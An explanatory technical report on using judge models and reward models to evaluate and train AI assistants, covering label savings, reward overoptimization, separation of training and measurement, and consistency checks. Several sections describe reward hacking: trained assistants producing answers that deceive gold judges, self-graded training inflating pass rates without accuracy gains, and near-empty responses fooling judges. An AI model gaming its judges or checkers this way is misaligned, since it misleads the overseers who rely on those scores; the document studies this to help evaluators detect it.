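The judge from the shop's 200-answer comparison has a ρ² of 0.28, so the shop would need about 490 labels. With fewer judge verdicts, the savings are smaller. Arawjo suggests aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and abandoning a judge if its ρ² is below 0.2, a range in which the worst simulated case gained only 6%.

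Dorner and colleagues measured how much labelling a judge could save on two benchmarks. On MMLU, where a judge's answers replaced the answer key, each label used with a judge was worth less than two labels without one, except when leading models of the time judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 predicted which chatbot answer experts would prefer, the value approached two for some of the six models but never reached it. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its firm answers helped on MMLU, but the value stayed below two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

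Those models are from 2024 or earlier, but the proof does not depend on a model's age. Savings in newer tests have been similar. In Arawjo's essay example, ρ² was 0.42, and 30 human ratings combined with the judge's scores gave as much precision as about 47 human ratings alone.

### The case for many cheap judges

Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, is more optimistic about weak judges. Li combined panels of 38 to 174 judges on four benchmarks in which one of two answers is correct. Li used labelled pairs to estimate each judge's reliability, then calibrated the combined score, adjusting it so that answers given 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. On every benchmark, calibrated panels of all the judges gave better probabilities than panels of the three or five most accurate judges.

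In principle, a weak judge can be useful. If it is right on only 30% of pairs, reversing its verdicts makes it right on 70%. A weak judge's disagreement can also signal that a pair is difficult. With ideal calibration, adding a judge can't make the probabilities worse, because the calibration can ignore it. On RewardBench, the full panel needed 75 labels to reach a level of performance that took the five best judges more than 300.

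The size of these gains is doubtful, though. On JudgeBench, a majority vote of the panel was right on 70% of pairs. After calibration, the panel's average loss was 0.023, where loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. To reach a loss that low, the calibrated panel must have favoured the correct answer on at least 96% of pairs. Rescaling the votes is unlikely to improve accuracy that much, unless the correct answer has the same label in nearly every pair and the calibration learns to predict that label. Teams using this method should randomise which answer comes first in their labelled data and check that the benefit remains.

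Li's argument is compatible with the limit on label savings because the two concern different uses of a judge. Li estimates confidence in individual verdicts on pairs like the labelled ones, which helps decide which answers a person should check. Dorner and colleagues estimate a new model's average score when nobody knows how the judge errs on that model. Combining more judges raises the limit on savings only if the combination makes fewer mistakes than the model being evaluated.

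Judge models can reduce the number of human labels needed much more when checking an answer is easier than producing it. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the maximum reduction rises from a factor of two to a factor of four. The shop could achieve this by giving its judge the order record and the relevant policy clause, but it would still need human labels from the new version to measure the actual reduction.

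## Keeping the reward model apart from the measurement

The error rates that employees measure for a judge hold only for replies similar to the ones they checked. If developers reward an assistant whenever the judge passes its reply, the assistant will write more of the replies that the judge wrongly passes, and the measured error rates will no longer apply. A score used as a training target is therefore weak evidence that the training worked.

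### How developers fit a reward model

Suppose the shop trains its own assistant. Employees read two replies to the same customer and choose the better one, many thousands of times. Engineers then take a language model, add an output that gives each reply a single number r, and fit it to the employees' choices. The standard method is the Bradley–Terry formula, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, write as

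P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

If reply A has a reward of 2 and reply B has a reward of 1, the formula predicts that employees will prefer A 73% of the time. Fitting minimises the sum of the penalty log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen)) over all pairs. For this pair, the penalty is 0.31 if the employee chose A and 1.31 if the employee chose B, so minimising the sum pushes the model to give the preferred reply a higher reward.

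Only differences between rewards for answers to the same question are meaningful. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that adding a constant to the rewards of all answers to one question doesn't change any predicted probability. So a reward of 5 for an answer about delivery and 3 for an answer about refunds doesn't mean that the delivery answer is better, and an average reward can't be read as a pass rate.

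Developers use rewards in two main ways. In best-of-n selection, the assistant writes n answers and the software keeps the one with the highest reward. In reinforcement learning, developers adjust the assistant itself so that high-reward answers become more likely. To measure how far either method has moved the assistant from its starting point, they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities of answers before and after. For best-of-n, the divergence is about log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms, or 1.8 for 16 answers and 5.9 for 1,024.

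A judge that wrongly passes one odd kind of answer does little harm if the assistant seldom writes it, but optimising for the judge's score makes such answers common. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each of three tasks, varying only the random seeds. The models' accuracy on ordinary test pairs differed by only about a point, yet they disagreed about which answers were best. When one model picked the best of several answers, models with a different pretraining seed rated its picks much lower than it did. On two of the tasks, two models with different pretraining seeds chose different winners from the same 16 answers more than half the time.

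### The true score rises, then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as optimisation continues. Human grading would have cost too much, so they let a large "gold" reward model stand in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they fitted smaller proxy reward models to these labels. They then optimised an assistant against each proxy and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score well:

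best-of-n: gold score = d(α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β × log d)

Here α sets the initial rate of improvement and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors cancel it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, it peaks at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers, where the gold score has risen by 1.25. At 60,000 answers the gain has fallen to 1.16, although the proxy score has kept rising. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

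Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the gold score, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat guessing. The models are old, and the gold model had the same architecture as the proxies. The gold score couldn't reveal errors that the gold model and the proxies shared, so real quality could have declined more steeply than the gold score did.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the amount of preference data. Their theory predicts that the achievable gain grows roughly as

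√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence. Once K exceeds log M, more optimisation brings no further gain and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of up to 4 billion and best-of-n selection from as many as 8,192 answers. The peak gold score rose with √(log M) as predicted. A plain log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy, but growth in proportion to M or √M fitted far worse.

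This makes extra data a slow remedy. By the √(log M) rule, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 brings a gain that could be repeated only by increasing the total to about 85 million. The experiments used neither human preferences nor reinforcement learning, so the figure is only a rough guide.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated Gao and colleagues' design with judge models as the proxies and gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. When the proxy judges scored answers without reasoning first, the gold score showed the familiar rise and fall. When they reasoned before scoring, the gold score reached very high levels, but the researchers read the answers and found that the assistants had learned a kind of answer that deceived the gold judge. These answers also deceived GPT-4.1, the usual judge for the public benchmark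 Arena-Hard, where a small Llama model won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash. A held-out judge's score that never falls is therefore not enough evidence of quality unless people also read some of the answers.

### One model as both judge and reward

Some developers have a model grade its own answers and then train it on the grades, which requires no human labels. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested this with Qwen3 4B on 1,319 school mathematics problems. An exact checker compared the final answers with the correct ones, but its results were not used in training. The share of its own answers that the model passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct went from 21% to 20%. When Zhou used exact matching as the reward instead, accuracy rose by about 3 points, and the judge still overstated it by as much as before.

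Judges from other families also accepted more of the model's wrong answers after training, although nobody had trained the model against them. A Llama judge accepted 57% of the wrong answers, up from 48%, and a Gemma judge accepted 92%, up from 76%. Requiring the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all to accept an answer still let through 55% of the wrong ones, up from 44%. These judges shared enough errors with the training judge that an evaluator who relied on them would have seen an improvement that didn't exist.

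The possible overstatement depends on how many answers are wrong. In the notation of the previous section, the gap between the judge's pass rate and the truth is

p − θ = (1 − θ) × (1 − q₀) − θ × (1 − q₁)

This gap can't exceed 1 − θ, the share of answers that are wrong. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without showing its working. In a test where the model could show its working and got about 84% right, the gap after training was only 9 points. For a shop assistant that is right 80% of the time, a judge could overstate the pass rate by at most 20 points, which would be enough to hide every failure.

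Zhou's most effective remedy was to make the judge commit to its own answer before using the model's. This cut the share of wrong answers the judge accepted from 72% to 1%, and the share stayed near zero when Zhou used this version of the judge as the reward. The shop could have its judge use the order record to work out the refund due before reading the assistant's reply. This method works only for questions with a definite answer that the judge can usually find.

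A judge model can accept a bad response even when it has the correct answer to compare against. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that judges with a reference answer often accepted responses that contained almost nothing. GPT-4o accepted some of these responses up to 35% of the time, and two large open models accepted some of them 60% to 90% of the time. The researchers discovered the problem when a training run collapsed and the model produced only such responses. Larger judges were often more vulnerable. Extra training on 20,000 incomplete answers marked as wrong reduced false acceptances to almost zero on the responses tested.

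That remedy may not hold against new responses of the same kind. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, including a later one in which five of ten training runs collapsed in a similar way. Hardening the judge prevented the collapses, but a new search found responses that the hardened judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time. Before the shop uses any judge as a reward, it should check that the judge rejects blank and irrelevant replies, which ordinary test sets seldom contain.

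### How much picking the best answer overstates quality

Best-of-n selection is simple enough to allow a mathematical limit on the damage. Suppose a panel of judges scores K candidate answers to one question and the shop sends the highest scorer. Afrin and Shihab prove that

expected overstatement ≤ b + √(2v × log K)

The overstatement is the winner's panel score minus its true quality. The offset b is how much, on average, the judges overrate all answers to that question. v is roughly the variance across candidates of the panel's average error.

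The proof takes only a few steps. Let zₖ be the panel's error on candidate k after subtracting b. The winner's error can't exceed the largest of the K errors, and for any positive number λ,

E[max zₖ] ≤ (1/λ) × log Σ E[exp(λzₖ)] ≤ (log K)/λ + λv/2

The first inequality holds because the exponential of the largest error is no greater than the sum of all the exponentials. The second uses the assumption that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance v. Setting λ = √(2 log K / v) minimises the right-hand side, which becomes √(2v × log K).

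Suppose each judge's errors have a variance of 1 on a ten-point scale and b is zero. Judges that share errors have a larger v as a panel, so the limits are:

| Panel | v | Limit for K = 16 | Limit for K = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1 | 2.35 points | 3.72 points |
| Four judges with independent errors | 0.25 | 1.18 points | 1.86 points |
| Four judges with an error correlation of 0.5 | 0.625 | 1.86 points | 2.94 points |
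| Unlimited judges with an error correlation of 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.67 points | 2.63 points |

Searching 64 times as many candidates raises the limit by only 58%. Correlation matters about as much as the size of the search, since four correlated judges have the same limit with 16 candidates as four independent ones have with 1,024. If the judges also score every answer half a point too high, each limit rises by half a point. This constant error doesn't affect which answer wins, so it doesn't change a related limit, 2√(2v × log K), on how much worse the winner can be than the best candidate.

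The limit applies only if the judges' scores are on a common scale and their errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. The candidates needn't be independent, but their errors must stay within the same bounds as the search proceeds. Reinforcement learning easily breaks that condition, because each round of training moves the assistant towards answers that the judges overrate. The shop can use the formula to think about choosing among 16 replies, but not to certify a model after weeks of training.

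Even when the assumptions hold, actual overstatement is usually well below the limit, and in Afrin and Shihab's simulations it never exceeded 56% of the limit. They also tested reward models on answers from two small assistants. With 32 candidate answers, replacing one reward model with a panel of four cut the overstatement from 1.19 to 0.80 for one assistant and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other. The loss compared with the best available answer fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. The four models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones.

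A further test used 120 school mathematics problems and a panel of five. For 44 problems, at least one of the 32 candidate answers was correct, but selecting by the panel's average score found a correct one for only 12. None of five other ways of using the scores did clearly better than the plain average. On average, the panel chose correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than its members did alone. The assistant was weak and produced few correct candidates, so the result may not apply to better models.

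### Ensembles and exact checkers as rewards

An ensemble of reward models can remove errors that only one member makes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that an ensemble almost always did better than a single reward model. In best-of-n selection, cautious rules, such as using the lowest score or penalising disagreement, prevented any decline in the gold score. Averaging the scores still allowed a decline when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, preventing the decline completely also required a small penalty for moving away from the original assistant. Gao and colleagues had found that such a penalty only acted like stopping training early, but they warned that this might depend on their settings.

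Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic, probably because they used preferences from people rather than from a gold model. Ensembles helped in their tests too, especially when the members had different pretraining seeds. However, all the members shared some faults, and optimisation amplified them. Assistants wrote summaries that were too short when the reward favoured factual accuracy and too long when it favoured general quality. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a formal reason why larger ensembles don't remove shared faults. As an ensemble grows, the assistant trained on it approaches the assistant that the members' average preference would produce, including any bias they share.

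Exact checkers avoid many of these faults and work well as rewards in mathematics and programming. They still make mistakes, and Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of mistake matters more than how often it occurs. Models can learn to trigger predictable mistakes but not random ones. In one study they review, reversing the rewards for 40% of the questions lowered a Qwen model's final score on a mathematics test only from 76% to 72%. In another, a checker wrongly accepted any answer with a particular feature that the model could produce, and accuracy fell from 86% to 0.6%.

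For example, the shop's refund checker might reject correct refunds recorded in an unusual format. This would slow training but would rarely teach the assistant anything harmful. A checker that rewards every refund of $100 or less, whether or not the customer is owed one, would teach the assistant to give money away. The shop should therefore focus on finding wrong answers that the checker accepts, especially those the assistant could easily produce. The evidence for this pattern is fairly narrow, because 44 of the 46 training studies in the survey used a Qwen model and most of the tasks were mathematical. Random errors also seriously disrupted training for some models. One Llama model's training collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed.

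### What reward model benchmarks predict

Developers first test reward models on benchmarks, because training an assistant to find out whether a reward model is good is expensive. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 questions in six areas. On most questions, the reward model must score the one correct answer above three incorrect ones, so guessing scores 25%.

Malik and colleagues tested whether a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 predicts how well it chooses answers. They had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers to questions from seven other benchmarks. The correlation between the scores and the quality of the choices was 0.87, so the benchmark is a good guide for best-of-n selection.

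RewardBench 2 was a much weaker guide for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained assistants with 17 reward models. Very low benchmark scores predicted poor results, but reward models that scored anywhere from 50% to 68% produced similarly good assistants. Some high-scoring reward models trained the assistant badly because their base model or training questions differed from the assistant's. This is still an improvement on the original RewardBench. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models, the original's scores correlated negatively with training results.

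Liu and colleagues saw a similar mismatch. After fine-tuning, their judges with and without reasoning agreed with the gold judge about equally, but training against them produced very different results. A developer can use benchmark scores to discard bad reward models, but has to try the remaining ones in training. The shop should probably build its reward model from the same base model as its assistant. The judge that measures the result should come from a different base model, because a related judge is more likely to share the reward model's errors.

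### Rules for keeping them apart

Developers have long used separate reward models for training and measurement. Eisenstein and colleagues describe an experiment from 2022 in which researchers split their human preference data in half and fitted one reward model to each half. They trained an assistant against one and measured it with the other. Both scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the assistant moved further from its starting point. Both reward models came from base models with the same pretraining data, so the measurement wasn't fully independent despite the separate labels, and the gap probably understated the problem.

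In a newer experiment, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and scientific questions. A judge model awarded credit for each criterion in a rubric, and a separate panel of three stronger judges from different developers scored the same answers without affecting the training. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the reward rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. The panel unanimously rejected 39% of newly earned credits early in the medical run and 65% by the end. With the stronger gpt-oss-120b as the training judge, the panel rejected only 15% to 21%, with no upward trend.

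The experiment also shows why the training reward is a bad way to choose a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from one point in training. The reward was highest at or near the last checkpoint in every run. But on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weaker judge scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. A developer could use HealthBench to choose the step 200 checkpoint, but that checkpoint's HealthBench score would no longer be an unbiased measurement, because the developer chose it for having the highest score.

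Any evaluation layer that helps choose a checkpoint is part of the training signal. Picking the best of 20 checkpoints inflates the winner's score, and so does picking the best of 40 prompts. Even a team that never trains a model therefore has to keep some measurements out of the selection process.

The shop could divide its layers like this:

| Purpose | Layer | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|
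| Training | A reward model fitted to employees' choices, and the refund checker | Engineers, at any time |
| Choosing a checkpoint or prompt | A judge from another model family, on one set of questions | Engineers, at any time |
| Measuring the chosen version | A second judge, and 200 answers graded blind by employees who supplied no training choices | The release team, after the engineers have made their choice |

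The layers that measure the model need new questions and a rubric written separately from the training rubric. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, strong judges that used the training rubric preferred the trained model to the original. Gupta and Joshi report that strong judges without a rubric preferred the original on 78% of questions. Training had made the answers more complete, which the rubric rewarded, but less accurate and less concise. A better judge using the same rubric would have missed the loss of accuracy and concision.

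Data used to tune a judge also can't show how good the judge is. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), engineers tuned a judge on 15 software projects until it agreed with people 80% of the time. On the full set of 54, agreement fell to 52%.

The 200 human grades matter most, because the second judge may share errors with the first, as Zhou and Liu and colleagues found. Gupta and Joshi also recommend measuring the training checker's errors on the model's own answers at the start and end of training. If the refund checker accepted 2% of bad answers at the start and 15% at the end, the assistant has probably learned to exploit it.

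The 200 questions, like a private benchmark, become less reliable the more they are used. If the release team tells the engineers that a failed version handles late parcels badly, and the engineers retrain it, the questions have influenced the training and the shop should draw new ones. If the team reports only whether a version passed, the questions stay reliable for longer, but a version that passes on the tenth attempt may have passed by luck.

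## Using consistency checks where no answer key exists

Suppose a customer asks the shop's assistant how likely a parcel is to arrive by Friday, and it answers 70%. Even after Friday, the shop can't tell from that one delivery whether 70% was right, because a parcel with a 70% chance of arriving on time is still late three times in ten. But the shop can ask in a fresh conversation how likely the same parcel is not to arrive by Friday. If the assistant answers 45%, at least one of its answers is wrong, because the two probabilities must add up to 100%.

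### What a violation proves

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, give the general form of this argument. Let x₁, x₂, … be questions and y₁, y₂, … their true answers, which may be unknown. A consistency rule consists of a relation P between questions and a relation Q between answers such that

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(y₁, y₂, …)

A model f is consistent with the rule if P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …) for all questions. When the questions satisfy P, the true answers satisfy Q, so if the model's answers don't, at least one of them is wrong. This doesn't show which one, and there may be more than one. The parcel's real chance of arriving on time might be 70%, 55% or 20%.

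Violations therefore give a minimum number of errors but no maximum. If the shop tests 300 separate pairs of questions and finds 24 genuine violations, at least 24 of the 600 answers (4%) are wrong. The other 276 pairs could contain any number of errors.

Software testers call this approach metamorphic testing. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) introduced it in *Metamorphic Testing* with examples such as a program that finds the shortest route between two points. On a large map, it is hard to check that no shorter route exists. But if the tester swaps the start and the destination, the distance must stay the same. The tester can also pick a point along the route, and the shortest distances to and from that point must add up to the total. One-way streets would invalidate the first rule but not the second, so a tester has to know when each rule applies. Terragni (2026) points out in *From Untestable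 to Testable* that a tester can write a rule once and then apply it to millions of inputs without labelling any of them.

### Chess, forecasts and bail decisions

Chess engines play far better than people, so people can't reliably grade an engine's evaluation of a single position. Fluri and colleagues tested the engine Leela Chess Zero, which scores positions from −1 (the player to move will lose) to 1 (the player to move will win). If White and Black exchange positions, along with the turn to move, only the colours have changed and the score must stay the same. They also used three other rules:

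| Change that should not affect the score | Positions | Score changed by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange the two players' positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Play the move Leela recommends | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |

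Large violations were rare, but in one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, then cut its estimate to 0% once Black had played it. Giving the engine eight times as much search reduced the number of violations only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Deliberately looking for bad cases turned up to nine times as many severe violations as random sampling. A low violation rate on ordinary questions is therefore weak evidence of consistency on unusual ones.

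The same study asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 for forecasts. The table shows how often their forecasts strongly violated each rule. For an event and its negation, a strong violation means that the two probabilities added up to less than 80% or more than 120%.

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4 told to consider the opposite question too |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
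| Rewording leaves the forecast unchanged | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Forecasts of sports records and running totals move in one direction over time | 42.0% | 16.0% | – |
| P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The last row looks worse than it is. The score for that rule is the square root of the gap between the two products, so a gap of only 0.04 counts as strong.

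To test legal decisions, the researchers gave GPT-3.5-turbo the criminal records of 1,560 defendants, along with versions that were clearly better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. They also had a smaller model judge whether court cases involved human rights violations. When they reworded the fact it weighted most heavily, it reversed half of its "no violation" decisions.

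### Scoring a violation as a trader's profit

Results are hard to combine when the rules have different thresholds. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) solves this by treating a model's probabilities as prices and calculating the profit a trader could guarantee. In this market, a trader who moves the price of an event from p to p′ earns log p′ − log p if the event happens and log(1 − p′) − log(1 − p) if it doesn't.

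Suppose the model gives an event probability a and its negation probability b. The trader moves these prices to t and 1 − t, which are consistent, and earns

2 log t − log(a(1 − b)) if the event happens

2 log(1 − t) − log((1 − a)b) if it doesn't

The trader chooses t so that the two amounts are equal, which guarantees a profit of

−2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

For the parcel, a is 0.70 and b is 0.45, so t is 0.63 and the profit is 0.024. Paleka and colleagues count a profit of 0.01 or more as a violation. A trader earns about that much when the two probabilities are 50% and 60%, which add up to 110%. Probabilities of 89% and 1% add up to 90%, so they are also ten points off, but they earn the trader 0.057 because an error of a given size matters more when an event is almost certain or almost impossible.

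Paleka and colleagues then tested whether consistency predicts accuracy. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). For some of their ten rules, the table gives the correlation across models between the trader's profit and the Brier score. Lower is better for both measures, so a high positive correlation means the more consistent models tended to be more accurate.

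| Rule | Questions from prediction markets | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A and B) lies within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| An event and its negation add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording leaves the forecast unchanged | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The simplest rules were poor guides on the news questions. Even the combined figures are only slightly higher than the correlations between the Brier score and error rates on the MMLU benchmark (0.55 and 0.38), so part of the relationship probably exists because stronger models do better in general.

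Those models date from 2024. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, on forecasts of the next day's share movements. They asked each model about 14 related events in separate conversations and calculated the profit per dollar staked that a trader could guarantee from its forecasts. This profit equals the distance from the model's forecasts to the nearest consistent set, where distance is the largest change to any single forecast. The measure therefore covers every logical relation among the events, not just a few selected rules.

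The profit ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores varied only from 0.197 to 0.216. Rankings of the models by the two measures were very similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Some models may have seen the outcomes in training, which would affect their accuracy scores. Still, the shop could reasonably use consistency to shortlist models for delivery forecasts, then check their forecasts against actual deliveries.

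### Testing whether a judge contradicts itself

Evaluators can test judge models in the same way. If a judge applies one standard throughout and prefers answer A to B and B to C, it must also prefer A to C. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAGE, a test that checks for this and for whether swapping two answers changes the verdict. SAGE has 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares all 15 pairs of answers in both orders, giving 30 verdicts per question. The six answers come from models of very different strength in the easy set and all from Gemini 2.5 Flash in the hard set.

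| Judge | Pairs whose verdict changed after a swap, easy set | Hard set | Verdicts per question that must change to give a consistent ranking, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% | 4.1 of 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.7% | 26.9% | 4.4 of 30 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% | 6.7 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% | 8.9 of 30 |
| People (50 questions) | 14.5% | 33.2% | 6.5 of 30 |

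The paper's summary reports inconsistency in nearly a quarter of difficult cases for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. The detailed results match that figure for Gemini but are much worse for GPT-5-Chat. The human figures aren't directly comparable, because different people judged the two orders, so they measure disagreement between people rather than one person's inconsistency.

The last column also gives a minimum error rate. Correct verdicts would form a consistent ranking, so on average at least 4.1 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 30 verdicts, or 14%, must be wrong. Nearly all of this minimum comes from the quarter of the 15 pairs, or 3.75, where swapping the order changes the verdict. Each of those pairs needs at least one verdict changed, so contradictions between different pairs require only about 0.3 more changes. A team that already shows its judge every pair in both orders would learn little more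 from testing for circular preferences.

Among 13 judges, those that contradicted themselves more often also made more errors on RewardBench 2 questions with known answers (a rank correlation of about 0.88). When Feng and colleagues had judges write one rubric per question and use it for every pair of answers, the share of verdicts that changed after the answers were swapped fell by 16%. Using a single rubric makes a judge more consistent, but it could also make the judge apply the same bad standard every time.

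### Consistent but wrong

A judge that always prefers the longer answer would get a perfect score on SAGE, because its verdicts don't depend on the order of the answers and ranking by length can't produce circular preferences. Similarly, a forecaster that gives every event a 50% chance satisfies the rules on negation and rewording. Andrews and Sarkar give the absurd but perfectly consistent example of a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%.

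Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, measured how many wrong answers get through. They applied 36 rules to three older models in about 560,000 tests, using questions with known answers so that they could compare the two methods:

| | Original answer correct | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rule satisfied | 53% | 27% |
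| Rule violated | 11% | 10% |

The rules caught only 10 of the 37 wrong original answers (about 27%), probably because a model that misinterprets a question usually misinterprets the reworded version too. But in 11% of the tests where the original answer was right, the rules found problems that an answer key for the original questions would have missed, often a wrong answer to the changed question.

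Training a model to satisfy the checks can make this failure much worse. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *FormaRL*, trained models to translate mathematical problems into the Lean language. A translation earned a reward if the Lean compiler accepted it and a judge model decided that it meant the same as the original. The researchers call the judge's part a consistency check, since it compares two texts and needs no reference translation. They measured its accuracy on correct translations and on deliberately altered ones:

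| Judge model | School and contest problems: correct accepted | Wrong rejected | University problems: correct accepted | Wrong rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88.5% | 98.6% | 76.8% | 93.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.3% | 92.2% | 78.6% | 79.7% |

At these rates, the chance of rejecting every wrong answer falls quickly as a model gets more attempts. If eight attempts are all wrong, the chance that the Qwen judge rejects every one is 0.922⁸ = 52% for the easier problems and 0.797⁸ = 16% for the university ones. Huang and colleagues give the same figures, which assume that the judge's mistakes on the eight attempts are independent. Real mistakes are probably correlated, so the true chances should be higher.

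Both checks were necessary. When the researchers rewarded only compiling, the model learned to give the same irrelevant statement for every problem, which compiled but never matched the original. When they rewarded only the judge's approval, 75% of the output passed the judge but almost none compiled. With both rewards, the model improved. People accepted 39% of a sample of its compiled translations, while the Qwen judge accepted 50%. The gap was about as large for a model that hadn't had this training, so the model doesn't seem to have learned to exploit the judge.

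Other attempts to improve consistency directly have had narrow effects. Telling GPT-4 to consider the opposite question reduced its violations of the negation rule but didn't help with the other rules. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove the trader's profit on selected rules. This made the forecasts more consistent on those rules, but didn't reliably improve their consistency on other rules or their accuracy. Training on real outcomes may work better. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites a study in which such training made forecasters more consistent, although they weren't trained for consistency.

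### Violations that are not errors

Cho and colleagues checked more than 900 reported violations by hand and found that only 62% were genuine. The most common cause of false alarms was a change to the question that altered its meaning too much or too little. In one case, a rule that introduces spelling mistakes turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about the capital of Chile. Other false alarms came from the program that compared the answers, which sometimes treated two acceptable answers as different.

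A change of context can also make two different answers correct. If the courier reports a delay at midday, the assistant can correctly say in the morning that a parcel should arrive by Friday and in the afternoon that it should arrive by Monday. Andrews recommends keeping the model in one role throughout a test, because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree. If the shop tells the assistant to act as a fraud investigator in one conversation and a sales adviser in another, different answers about the same order aren't necessarily a fault.

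Majority votes need similar care because they can be circular even when each voter is consistent. Suppose three employees rank three replies as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This circle reflects the employees' different standards and doesn't mean that any of them made a mistake.

### Choosing rules, setting tolerances and following up

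Terragni suggests starting with five to ten rules, running them automatically whenever the system changes and tracking the violation rate over time. The shop's list might include these:

| Change to the customer's question | What must hold | Exception to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Reword it | The refund stays the same | The new wording adds or drops a fact |
| Add that the customer is anxious | The refund stays the same | The reason for the anxiety matters, such as a dangerous fault |
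| Make the return ten days later | A refusal can't become an approval | The shop has extended its deadline in the meantime |
| Return two items instead of one | The refund is the sum of the two separate refunds | The customer bought them with a multi-buy discount |
| Move the purchase from last week to last year | An approval becomes a refusal | The product has a longer guarantee |

The last rule matters because an assistant that approves every return would satisfy the first three. The shop can also try its rules on wrong answers that employees have already found, and drop any rule that never catches one. It should ask the related questions in separate conversations, as different customers would. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions to GPT-OSS-120B at once, its inconsistency almost disappeared, but a customer who asks only one question doesn't get that benefit. The shop should also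 check that irrelevant remarks don't change the answers, since adding "my gut says the probability is around 70%" raised the same model's inconsistency about tenfold.

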